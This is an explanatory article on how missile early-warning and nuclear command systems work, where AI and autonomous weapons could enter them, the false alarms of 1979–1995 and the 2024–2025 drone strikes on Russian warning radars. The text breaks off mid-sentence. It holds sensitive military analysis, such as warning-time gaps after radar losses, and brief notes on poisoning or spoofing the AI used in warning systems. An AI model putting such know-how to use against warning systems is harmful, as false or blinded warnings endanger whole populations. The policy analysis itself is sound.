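# Autonomous weapons and AI-enabled hacking of missile early-warning systems as routes to large-scale war

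## How missile warning, nuclear launch decisions and autonomous weapons work

Artificial intelligence could help start or widen a major war through autonomous weapons or through the hacking of missile early-warning systems. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets on their own once a person has activated them. Early-warning systems are the satellites, radars, data links and command centres that nuclear-armed states use to detect missile launches and report them to leaders. An attacker could corrupt such a system to make a government believe that missiles were on the way, or blind it so that the government could not tell whether any were. There is no public record of AI being used to break into a nuclear early-warning system. The concern is based on related events, such as false alarms, strikes on radars, cyber operations against air defences and accidents with automated weapons.

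Early warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment that carry warnings to leaders and launch orders to nuclear forces. In *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, Cortino and Murphy (2026) count more than 250 components in the American system and describe it as a patchwork that grew over decades. Its designers follow the "always/never" rule, which requires that the weapons always fire when the president orders it and never without that order. These requirements conflict because most checks against a mistaken launch would also delay the response to a real attack.

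### From heat signature to alert

The first sign of a ballistic missile attack is the heat of the engine exhaust, which American satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System detect from high orbit. Cortino and Murphy put detection within minutes of liftoff. China's infrared satellites reportedly detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre in three to four minutes, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025). The engines burn only in the opening minutes of flight. The missile then coasts, and large ground radars track it along its path. The American radars are in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain.

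Much of what outsiders know about the next stage comes from a 2011 instruction by US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act. Its director, Peter Hayes, analyzes all 111 pages in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026). Later orders may have replaced the document, but Hayes judges that the basic design still holds.

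Missile warning involves detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking a launch out of background noise such as aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means working out, from the location and direction of the launch, whether it threatens the United States, its forces or its allies. Notification means passing the result to command centres. Each task has its own rate of false reports, which operators can adjust but never bring to zero.

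On a quiet shift, the operators who run the infrared satellites from Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado detect between six and 20 missiles, Hayes notes. In a war like the one between Iran and Israel in June 2025, the armies may fire hundreds in a day. The operators turn the satellite data into event reports, which go to warning centres at STRATCOM and at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian headquarters whose commander assesses whether an attack on North America is under way. If a regional command cannot make the assessment for its own area, STRATCOM makes it instead.

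The same satellites also feed a second reporting channel, for short-range missiles aimed at forces in the field. Flight times are so short that commanders put speed ahead of avoiding false reports, the reverse of the priority in the nuclear channel. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, before a report goes out. In a crisis or a war the site commander may drop the second action. The safeguard against accidental release can therefore disappear when a false report would do the most harm. Hayes worries that errors in the regional channel could spread to the nuclear one, since the two share sensors and ground stations.

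### Why a warning needs two kinds of sensor

The main protection against a false alarm is dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor must confirm a warning. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives the standard definition, which requires two independent sources "using different physical principles", usually infrared satellites and radars. A single cause rarely produces a false warning in both. Sunlight on high cloud can look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, as it did to a Soviet satellite in 1983, but it returns no radar echo.

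Even with this rule, infrared satellite data alone might be enough to wake the president, Hays (2026) writes in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists. (Peter Hays, a former Pentagon space adviser, is not Peter Hayes of Nautilus.) The rule also depends on both sensors working. STRATCOM's instruction rates a sensor system "green" when it covers at least 75 percent of the threat area, so a system rated green can still have gaps, and losing a radar removes the second check on the area it covered.

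A further limit, which matters more for hacking, is that the satellite and radar data streams are independent only until they are merged. The American system combines them into a single assessment, and a fault or an intruder at or beyond that point could in principle make it look as if both sensors agreed. This is an inference from the system's layout, and no public source describes anyone doing it.

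AI could blur the two-sensor rule even if nobody hacks the system. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, read Chinese military and technical writing on missile warning and found a strong interest in using machine learning to combine measurements from many sensors into one assessment. This assessment may well be more accurate on average, but an officer who receives a single high-confidence answer may be unable to tell whether radar and infrared each supported it, and with minutes left may not ask. Richter and Tom think China probably lacks a firm two-sensor requirement, although it now has both kinds of sensor. Their evidence is indirect, consisting of journal articles, a military textbook and the fact that they found little discussion of political safeguards. They acknowledge that outsiders cannot establish the actual rule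 with high confidence.

### Minutes for a decision

As a warning becomes more certain, American officers hold a series of conferences over secure lines. Hays describes early conferences to assess the sensor data, a missile attack conference to confirm the details of the launch and review the options, and a final one to oversee the sending of orders. The president joins the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders, hears their assessment and chooses a response. The decision is the president's alone, and the Congressional Research Service notes that neither the military nor Congress can overrule it, though officers may question an order's legality. The president proves their identity with codes from a card, and the Pentagon and STRATCOM send short encrypted messages to silo crews, submarines and bombers. Unlike bombers, land-based missiles cannot be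 recalled once launched.

A long-range missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. To launch its own missiles before the warheads arrive, the United States has to complete detection, assessment, the conference, the decision and the launch within the flight time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide. If so, the other steps take at least 20 minutes of a 30-minute flight, and a submarine missile with a 15-minute flight would leave the president no time to decide unless those steps were shortened. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness. It's not designed to debate the decision."

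Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after detecting an attack but before its warheads land. The alternative is to absorb the attack and retaliate with the weapons that survive, which is called a second strike. Missile submarines make waiting possible because they are hard to find, which makes them the most survivable part of the American force. Land-based missiles create pressure not to wait because every adversary knows where their silos are. The United States does not say which course it would take. Hays writes that American plans contain elements of both and that the ambiguity is deliberate. Hays uses "launch under attack" for a response after the first detonations, while the Congressional Research Service uses it for a prompt launch.

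Critics of launch on warning point to the false warnings of the Cold War. They argue that a president who could not launch hastily would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that the president already has the option to wait, that having both options strengthens deterrence, and that no president would read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. The last argument is reasonable for a malfunction, which tends to produce odd or partial signals. It is weaker for a forged warning, because the forger would try to make it look unambiguous.

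Russia and the United States are the only states that keep large forces ready to launch on warning. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that in January 2026 between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American, with smaller numbers in France and Britain. High alert makes a launch on warning possible but does not prove that a leader would order one, and alert missiles on submarines are also kept for a second strike.

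It is unclear whether China has adopted launch on warning. The U.S. Department of Defense reports that China is working towards an "early warning counterstrike", another name for launch on warning, and has probably loaded more than 100 missile silos to support it. In December 2024 Chinese forces fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, which they would need to be able to do under such a posture. But Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, conclude that China has the warning sensors, alert missiles and command structure for a rudimentary version but does not appear to have adopted it yet. An official Chinese text in a collection by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities the country is improving,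 which is consistent with China either having adopted the posture or not.

### Entanglement and the ways a war turns nuclear

Nuclear and conventional forces share a good deal of equipment, so an attack on one mission also affects the other. This is called entanglement. American infrared satellites detect both conventional and nuclear missiles and help to trigger missile defences. The hardened communications satellites that would transmit a nuclear order mostly carry ordinary military traffic. Russia's Iskander launcher fires short-range missiles with either kind of warhead, and the side under attack cannot tell which kind is coming.

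A state might attack an early-warning satellite because it helps an enemy shoot down conventional missiles. The enemy would also lose part of its nuclear warning, and might conclude that a nuclear strike is next. General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, called the American infrared warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". If a warning system is hacked, the victim may also not know whether the intruder is spying, preparing to blind the system or already feeding it false data.

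Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, in a 2025 paper for SIPRI, use a common division of escalation into deliberate, inadvertent and accidental. Applied to nuclear war, the terms work as follows:

- **Deliberate escalation** is nuclear use as a chosen strategy. A state that is losing a conventional war fires a nuclear weapon to force its enemy to stop.
- **Inadvertent escalation** is nuclear use that grows, unintended, out of conventional fighting. One side bombs a radar to clear a path for its aircraft, and the other takes this for the start of a nuclear attack and launches.
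- **Accidental escalation** is nuclear use that nobody decided on. A technical fault or a rogue crew sends off a missile without any order from the leader.

A launch in response to a false alarm is hard to classify as deliberate or accidental, because a leader orders it, but only because of an unintended error. Chernavskikh and Palayer count "mistaken or unauthorized actions" as accidental, which would cover such a launch. "Accidental" fits less well if a hacker planted the false alarm, since the hacker meant to deceive, though perhaps not to start a nuclear war.

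### What makes a weapon autonomous

Autonomy in a weapon concerns how it searches for, selects and attacks a target. For example, two drones may be the same size and carry the same explosive. A pilot flies the first over a video link, chooses a vehicle on the screen and steers the drone into it. If jamming cuts the link, the attack fails. The second drone's operator gives it an area and a type of target, such as tanks, and launches it. The drone searches the area, its software compares the camera image with stored examples, and it dives on whatever matches. The operator may never learn which vehicle it hit. Only the second drone is an autonomous weapon. Adding an autopilot to keep the first drone steady in the wind would not make it one, because a person would still choose the target.

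The usual shorthand for human involvement describes where the person stands in relation to the "loop" of decisions:

| Degree of involvement | What the person does | What happens if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approves each attack | No attack |
| Human on the loop | Supervises, and can stop attacks the machine begins | The attack goes ahead |
| Human out of the loop | Activates the weapon and sets its limits beforehand | The attack goes ahead |

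The labels don't indicate how good the human judgement is. A supervisor with a few seconds to veto an attack has little real control, and a person who must approve each attack may accept the machine's output without enough checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, raises the same concern about software that recommends targets, since operators may have no time to assess its suggestions with so much data coming through. Armed forces still have a strong reason to accept less human involvement, because a weapon that needs no radio link keeps working when the enemy jams radio signals.

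Official definitions also depend on the operator's role. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, whose 2012 wording the Federation of American Scientists reproduced, treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The directive does not ban such weapons. In the January 2023 version, the U.S. Department of Defense requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but "appropriate" is open to wide interpretation. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days, in part to remove barriers to rapid deployment. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, concerned that a hurried revision could cut testing short and weaken human judgement. States have not agreed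 on an international definition, which has been a persistent problem in the treaty talks in Geneva.

### Where AI can enter

Missile warning has used automation for decades. American engineers used computers to process air-defence radar data in the 1950s, and by the 1970s software was recognising missile plumes in satellite data. Machine-learning software instead learns patterns from examples, and its operators often cannot reconstruct how it reached an answer.

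AI is meant to help missile-warning systems recognize a launch faster and more reliably. Messmer argues that this could give leaders more time to think and to calm a crisis, but could also produce new false positives. The risk of false positives arises because developers have very little data from real nuclear crises to train on, so a model that performs well in peacetime may misread one. Data fusion, which merges many sensors into one picture, improves coverage when a single sensor fails but weakens dual phenomenology, as Richter and Tom describe.

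Commanders can also use AI for advice. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials, Pranay Vaddi suggests that a president could use a model to identify which targets others have already destroyed, or which matter less to the political aim. The other official, Chris McGuire, calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong. McGuire thinks AI belongs throughout warning and detection, and that only the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president.

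For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (2025), Shaw, Williams and colleagues interviewed 32 experts in nuclear security and technology on behalf of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit. They started from the concern that a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient, because AI can undermine the information on which people decide. Even a president with sole authority to launch depends on sensors, the software that combines their data, and advisers. The interviewees also saw an opportunity for AI to give leaders warnings they could trust more.

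The weapon itself can also be autonomous. According to Vaddi, none of the systems that deliver American nuclear weapons has this sort of autonomy. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly operate autonomously after its release. Autonomy is much more advanced in conventional weapons.

Finally, AI can help both attackers and defenders of the networks that connect these systems. In an example from Chernavskikh and Palayer, an attacker uses AI to break into a space system that serves both nuclear and conventional forces, and the victim might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. An attacker can also target the AI itself by tampering with its training data or feeding it inputs that cause errors. Defenders can use similar AI tools to search their own systems for weaknesses and intrusions.

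The US military has so far put little of its AI effort into nuclear operations. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote on AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though some work on NC3 cybersecurity continued. They said the Pentagon's most notable recent use of AI was in intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. Chernavskikh and Palayer think such conventional uses can still raise the nuclear risk, because they push commanders to react faster and because conventional and nuclear operations share so much equipment.

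## False alarms in missile warning, 1979 to 1995

Four false alarms between 1979 and 1995 show how officers behave when a warning system reports an attack that is not happening. As far as anyone knows, no intruder was involved in any of them. Faults in American computer systems caused two, sunlight set off a Soviet warning satellite in the third, and the fourth began with a real rocket that Russian radar crews did not expect.

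### Test data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's command post in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a mass Soviet attack with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Jimmy Carter in a top-secret memo, attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown wrote that the operators could not tell at first that the attack was false, and that they properly began the procedures for a real one. The Pentagon's command centre called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that brings in the president.

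Officers could tell the warning was false because some sensors sent their data straight to other command posts as well as to NORAD. Within 60 seconds, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, saw that the satellites and radars were working normally and reporting no launches. The conference dismissed the warning in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counting from the first test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way.

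By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also went on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists says missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, and Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says both forces were on full alert. But Brown told Carter in a secret memo that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. Brown had an interest in reassuring people, but his memo is still better evidence than later accounts, in which the detail about bomber crews may come from the alarms of June 1980.

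NORAD was testing new computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow crossed to the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records, calls this a distortion. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but had not received the money. After the alarm it got a separate test facility for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors.

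The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter within days. He called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and wanted such errors ruled out completely, according to the message that Vance (1979) passed on as secretary of state. William Odom, the White House military aide who had forwarded Brown's memo, dismissed the complaint in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* as the start of a propaganda campaign. It may have been partly that, but the concern was reasonable, because fighters and a command plane taking off in response to a false alarm could look to the other side like preparations for an attack.

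### A faulty chip, June 1980

Seven months later NORAD's computers sent out false warnings three times in ten days. The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. The second, on 3 June, lasted about half an hour. Brown reconstructed it for Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, investigated it for the Senate. Together they give this sequence:

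- **2:26 a.m., Washington time:** SAC's display shows two submarine-launched missiles, and seconds later 200.
- **Within 2 minutes:** SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
- **After 6 minutes:** SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles, supposedly reported by the early-warning radars.
- **After 12 minutes:** The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 that have supposedly already landed.
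- **After 32 minutes:** The Pentagon ends its threat assessment conference, and SAC ends its alert a minute later.

SAC had telephoned NORAD near the start and learned that NORAD's own screens were empty. Hart and Goldwater write that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors reported nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of any plausible attack, and different command posts had different numbers.

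The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to close the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But standing procedures required Pacific Command to get its airborne command post ready when such a conference was called. The plane took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat, and according to the National Security Archive it stayed up for several hours.

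The cause was in the communications equipment. To check that the lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty circuit randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own display received its data by another route, so the officers there could not see what they were sending. Engineers installed a program to catch the error, then ran the system in the same configuration to find the source. On 6 June the fault came back, the program failed to detect it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Investigators blamed a chip worth 46 cents, but Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests.

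Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly at each step. They were less sure that the same people could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead officers to ignore a real warning.

Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, told one of the best-known stories about these alarms, but he probably gave the wrong date. He wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning on 9 November 1979 to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Kimball places the call on 3 June 1980, and the details fit that date better. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m.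 and lasted long enough for three calls, and the count on SAC's display rose from 200 missiles to 2,020. The National Security Archive also has a note in which Odom described listening to the 3 June conference as "eerie". Gates seems to have combined the two incidents, because he blamed an exercise tape, which was the cause of the November alarm.

### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, September 1983

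The evidence for the Soviet alarm is thinner and comes mostly from Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, and Yury Votintsev, a retired general who made the alarm public in the 1990s. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, in a bunker south of Moscow, the computer behind the Soviet Union's new infrared satellites reported the launch of one American land-based missile. It then reported four more and rated the warning highly reliable.

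Petrov had a few minutes to decide what to tell headquarters, and he reported a false alarm. He later gave several reasons: an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five; the satellite system was new and he did not trust it; and the operators who checked the satellite images could not see a rocket plume. Ground radars had also detected nothing, but this was weak evidence at first, because missiles from the United States would have stayed below the radars' horizon for many minutes. Petrov recalled putting the odds that the alarm was real at about even and waiting 23 minutes to be sure. Investigators traced the signals to sunlight reflected from high clouds at an unlucky angle to the satellite. There is no public evidence that Soviet nuclear forces went on alert.

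The false alarm came three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. According to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), a secret American review concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" in 1983.

Petrov's job was to assess the satellite data and report it, and others would have decided whether to retaliate. Many retellings nonetheless credit him with single-handedly preventing a nuclear war. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no one person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, since a launch required confirmation from several systems. The mission had a reputation to protect, but the Soviet command did have radars as a second check. Petrov's report of a false alarm still mattered because it kept his superiors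 from receiving a warning marked as reliable and endorsed by an officer, in a month when Soviet leaders might have been inclined to believe it.

### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the island of Andøya, off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators tracked it correctly, but it was larger than earlier Norwegian research rockets, and its first minutes of flight resembled those of a missile fired from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea. A single such missile could, in theory, blind Russia's radars by exploding high over the country before a larger attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

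The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase" for the first time. The briefcase is a portable terminal for consulting commanders and authorising a launch. Within several minutes the radar data showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, towards Svalbard, and the alert ended.

In popular accounts, Yeltsin was minutes from ordering a nuclear strike. Sceptics, among them Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubt that he came that close. A single rocket was a poor reason to launch, relations with Washington were fairly good, and Yeltsin, then fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya, had a motive to show Russia's readiness. No public record establishes how far Russian forces raised their alert. Even if the sceptics are right, the two-sensor rule would have been of limited use, because a real rocket had taken off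 and a satellite could have confirmed the launch.

### Why the same alarm means more in a crisis

In 1979 American officers held 78 conferences on detections that might threaten North America and 1,544 on routine matters, according to Hart and Goldwater. From January 1979 to June 1980, four alarms went as far as a threat assessment conference. One was in October 1979, when a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched off Oregon. Odom took the call at four in the morning and told Brzezinski that it made one "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Another followed a real Soviet training launch of submarine missiles in March 1980. A White House memo published by the State Department records that the conference ended after five minutes, once officers knew that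 the missiles had come down in Kamchatka.

How much an alarm should worry a leader depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, makes this exact. If p is the chance of an attack in a given hour, d the chance that the system detects a real attack, and f the chance of a false alarm in an hour without one, then:

Chance of attack given an alarm = (d × p) ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

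These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones. Suppose that the chance of an attack in any peacetime hour is 1 in 10 million, that the system detects 99 percent of attacks, and that it gives one false alarm per 10,000 hours, or about one every 14 months. Over 10 billion such hours, the system would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and give about a million false alarms. About 0.1 percent of alarms, 990 in roughly 1,001,000, would therefore be real attacks.

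If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000 per hour, a million hours would again include 1,000 attacks and 990 detections, but only about 100 false alarms. An alarm from the same equipment would then mean a 91 percent chance of attack.

| Situation | Chance of attack per hour | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 in 10 million | 1 per 10,000 hours | 0.1% |
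| Crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 10,000 hours | 91% |
| Crisis, with more false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 hours | 50% |
| Peacetime, with better filtering | 1 in 10 million | 1 per 100,000 hours | 1% |
| Crisis, with better filtering | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 100,000 hours | 99% |

People are more ready to believe a false alarm during a crisis. In November 1979 an officer could reasonably assume that the screen was wrong. In the middle of a war scare the reasonable assumption is closer to the opposite, but a leader who acts on a 91 percent chance that an attack is real will still be wrong 9 percent of the time. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whom the National Security Archive cites, similarly argues that if the American alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension, officials might have been jumpier and launched bombers, or worse.

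The 91 percent figure depends heavily on how common false alarms are and on what counts as an alarm. It assumes that false alarms stay as rare as in peacetime, but in a crisis armies move forces, fire test missiles and make their sensors more sensitive. If false alarms became ten times as frequent, the chance that an alarm was real would fall to about 50 percent. Counting the four threat assessment conferences as the alarms, about one every 3,300 hours, would give 76 percent in the crisis case, while counting every detection that seemed possibly threatening, at the 1979 rate, would give 10 percent.

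A second sensor changes the result much more. If a radar with an independent 99 percent chance of detecting an attack reports nothing by the time it should have picked up the missiles, the crisis estimate drops from 91 percent to about 9 percent. Without a working radar, a leader's estimate stays at 91 percent.

### Would machine learning have helped?

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, collects the main arguments that AI would help prevent false alarms. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was likely to be a missile. Software could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect broken equipment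 from odd patterns in sensor readings. American satellites already matched signatures in 1980, and Hart and Goldwater described the difficulty of keeping them sensitive enough to catch every missile without overwhelming the operators. A better classifier could ease this trade-off.

Such software might have helped most in 1983. A model that had learned how sunlit cloud looks from each satellite position might have rejected the five reported launches, but the satellites were new, so engineers might not have had examples of that particular alignment to train on. Signature matching would not have prevented the American alarms, because the sensors were right and the errors arose later in the warning system. Fault detection might have helped in June 1980, when 2s were appearing in messages that should have contained only zeros. An ordinary program that compared outgoing messages with incoming data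 would also have helped, and NORAD added one afterwards. In 1995 a classifier would probably have identified the rocket correctly as a rocket, but the missing information was in a letter from Norway giving notice of the launch. Software would have helped only if someone had entered that notice into it.

The shortage of crisis data that Messmer describes also limits testing. Engineers can measure how often a model gives false alarms in peacetime, but they have to rely on simulations to estimate how it would perform in a real attack, and those simulations contain assumptions about how an enemy would behave.

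Agahi makes a related distinction between detecting a launch and deciding whether it is a threat, which depends on political and military context that AI may lack. Petrov, for example, reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. Programmers could give a machine the same rule, but applying it automatically would be dangerous because an enemy might begin with a few missiles aimed at leaders or radars. Petrov could consider the rule together with his doubts about the equipment. A model could also do this, but only if its designers had thought of such doubts beforehand and built it to consider them.

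Of the objections, these alarms most directly support the one about automation bias, because people caught the errors by refusing to take a computer's output at face value. Crews of automated air-defence batteries found this harder in Iraq in 2003. SIPRI adds the risk of deskilling, in which operators lose the ability to do a task that the machine usually does for them. Better filtering would increase this risk. If it cut false alarms tenfold without missing more attacks, an alarm in the crisis example would be 99 percent likely to be real. Having far fewer false alarms would be a large gain, but officers would have less practice with them and more reason to believe the next one.

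Experts at a February 2026 roundtable, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), warned that using AI to merge data from early-warning sites could increase the risk of accidental error. They saw less risk in uses such as maintenance and limited monitoring. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 support this view. Officers dismissed both by looking at the satellite and radar data separately from NORAD's processed picture, and SAC later changed its instructions so that, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare the two before sending crews to the bombers. Merging the data into a single assessment would remove this check, while software that flags a mismatch between the sensors and the display would strengthen it.

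## Drone and missile attacks on warning radars, 2024 to 2026

Missile-warning radars help officers dismiss false alarms. Between 2024 and 2026 Ukraine and Iran attacked such radars, mostly with drones that cost far less than their targets. Ukraine damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024 and tried to hit another at Orsk. A year later, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine destroyed nuclear-capable bombers on Russian airfields. Iran damaged a large American-made warning radar in Qatar at the start of the 2026 war. Nobody used nuclear weapons in response, and analysts disagree about how reassuring that is.

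### Armavir and Orsk, May 2024

In April 2024, Ukrainian drones targeted a Russian warning radar at Kovylkino, about 360 miles from the border, according to UNN's *Ukraine may have crossed Putin's nuclear red line*. That radar detects aircraft as well as missiles. In May, Ukrainian drones targeted Voronezh radars, the large fixed installations that Russia built to detect a nuclear missile attack.

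The Armavir station in southern Russia has two early-warning radars, each with a range of about 6,000 km. It is more than 300 miles from the nearest Ukrainian-held territory, according to Global Conflict Hub's *Map Shows Ukraine's Record-Breaking Hits on Russian Nuclear Warning Sites* (2024). Ukrainian drones struck it on 22 or 23 May 2024. A satellite image from 23 May shows debris around one radar building, and photographs from the ground show severe damage to both, according to The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* (2024). Liang (2024), in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*, more cautiously says the attack damaged at least one. The online inventory *Early warning* lists both radars as operational in 2026, but no public evidence shows when, or whether, they came back into service.

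On 26 May a drone targeted a much more distant radar at Orsk, near the border with Kazakhstan and about 1,500 km from Ukrainian-held territory. Satellite images showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the radar, Liang reports. A Ukrainian official confirmed that the country's military intelligence agency had carried out both attacks but would not say whether the drone had damaged anything at Orsk, according to *US concerned about Ukraine strikes on Russian nuclear radar stations* (2024), a Washington Post story in the Anchorage Daily News.

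Ukraine's stated reason was that the radars tracked its drones and missiles. An American official told the Post that the sites had played no part in the war. Geometry supports the American view for most weapons. Radar beams travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth curves away beneath them, so distant objects stay hidden unless they fly high:

Lowest visible height ≈ distance² ÷ (2 × Earth's radius)

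Much of Crimea is around 500 km from Armavir, so the formula puts the lowest height the radar can see there at 500² ÷ (2 × 6,371), or about 20 km. Radar waves bend slightly in the air and can reach a little lower, but drones and ordinary aircraft fly well below that height. ATACMS, the American short-range ballistic missile that Ukraine had begun firing at Crimea, is a harder case. Theodore Postol, a physicist who studies missile warning, writes in Responsible Statecraft's *Droning Russia’s nuke radars is the dumbest thing Ukraine can do* that these missiles climb no higher than 40 km and that the radars could not detect them reliably.

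Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, thinks the Armavir radar could probably detect some of the missiles, but that hitting it brought only a modest gain because the missiles had been getting through while it was working. Acton sees no direct military benefit in attacking the Orsk radar, which watches the Middle East and western China.

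There is no public evidence that AI guided either attack. A radar building does not move, so an operator can enter its coordinates into a drone's autopilot before launch. Flying to preset coordinates does not make a drone an autonomous weapon.

### What Russia could no longer see

The Armavir radars face southwest and southeast. They cover the eastern Mediterranean and the Persian Gulf, and would also detect missiles launched from American submarines in the Indian Ocean. Missiles from silos in the United States would come from the north, where Russia has other radars.

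Postol works through the example of a missile launched towards Moscow from the sea west of India, on a fairly low path that takes 18 to 19 minutes. With Armavir working, Russia would first detect the missile after about six minutes. Without it, radars near Moscow would detect the missile two or three minutes later, and would need another minute or two of tracking before they could raise the alert. The delay matters because Russian leaders would then have, by Postol's estimate, six or seven minutes at most to decide how to respond.

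Experts disagree about how far Russia's satellites could make up for the loss of the Armavir radar. Postol writes that they watch only the American missile fields, and not around the clock, because that would take nine satellites and Russia had four. According to *Early warning*, four of the newer satellites could cover all likely launch areas continuously, though reliable detection would probably take ten. If Postol is right, Armavir would have been the first sensor to detect an attack from the south, and losing it delays the warning. If *Early warning* is right, satellites would detect the attack first, but officers could no longer check their reports against a radar. Since late 2024 there have also been doubts about how many of the four satellites still work.

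Acton judges that Russia's radar network has enough overlap to have lost little performance. He is more concerned that Russia could not know whether Ukraine would attack again. A government that fears it might miss an American first strike has more reason to launch on a doubtful warning, so even Russia's opponents have an interest in Russian radars that work.

### Operation Spiderweb, June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked part of Russia's nuclear force itself. Its security service, the SBU, had smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and launched them from cargo trucks parked near four air bases, according to *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* reports that one base was 4,300 km from Ukraine and another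 1,800 km.

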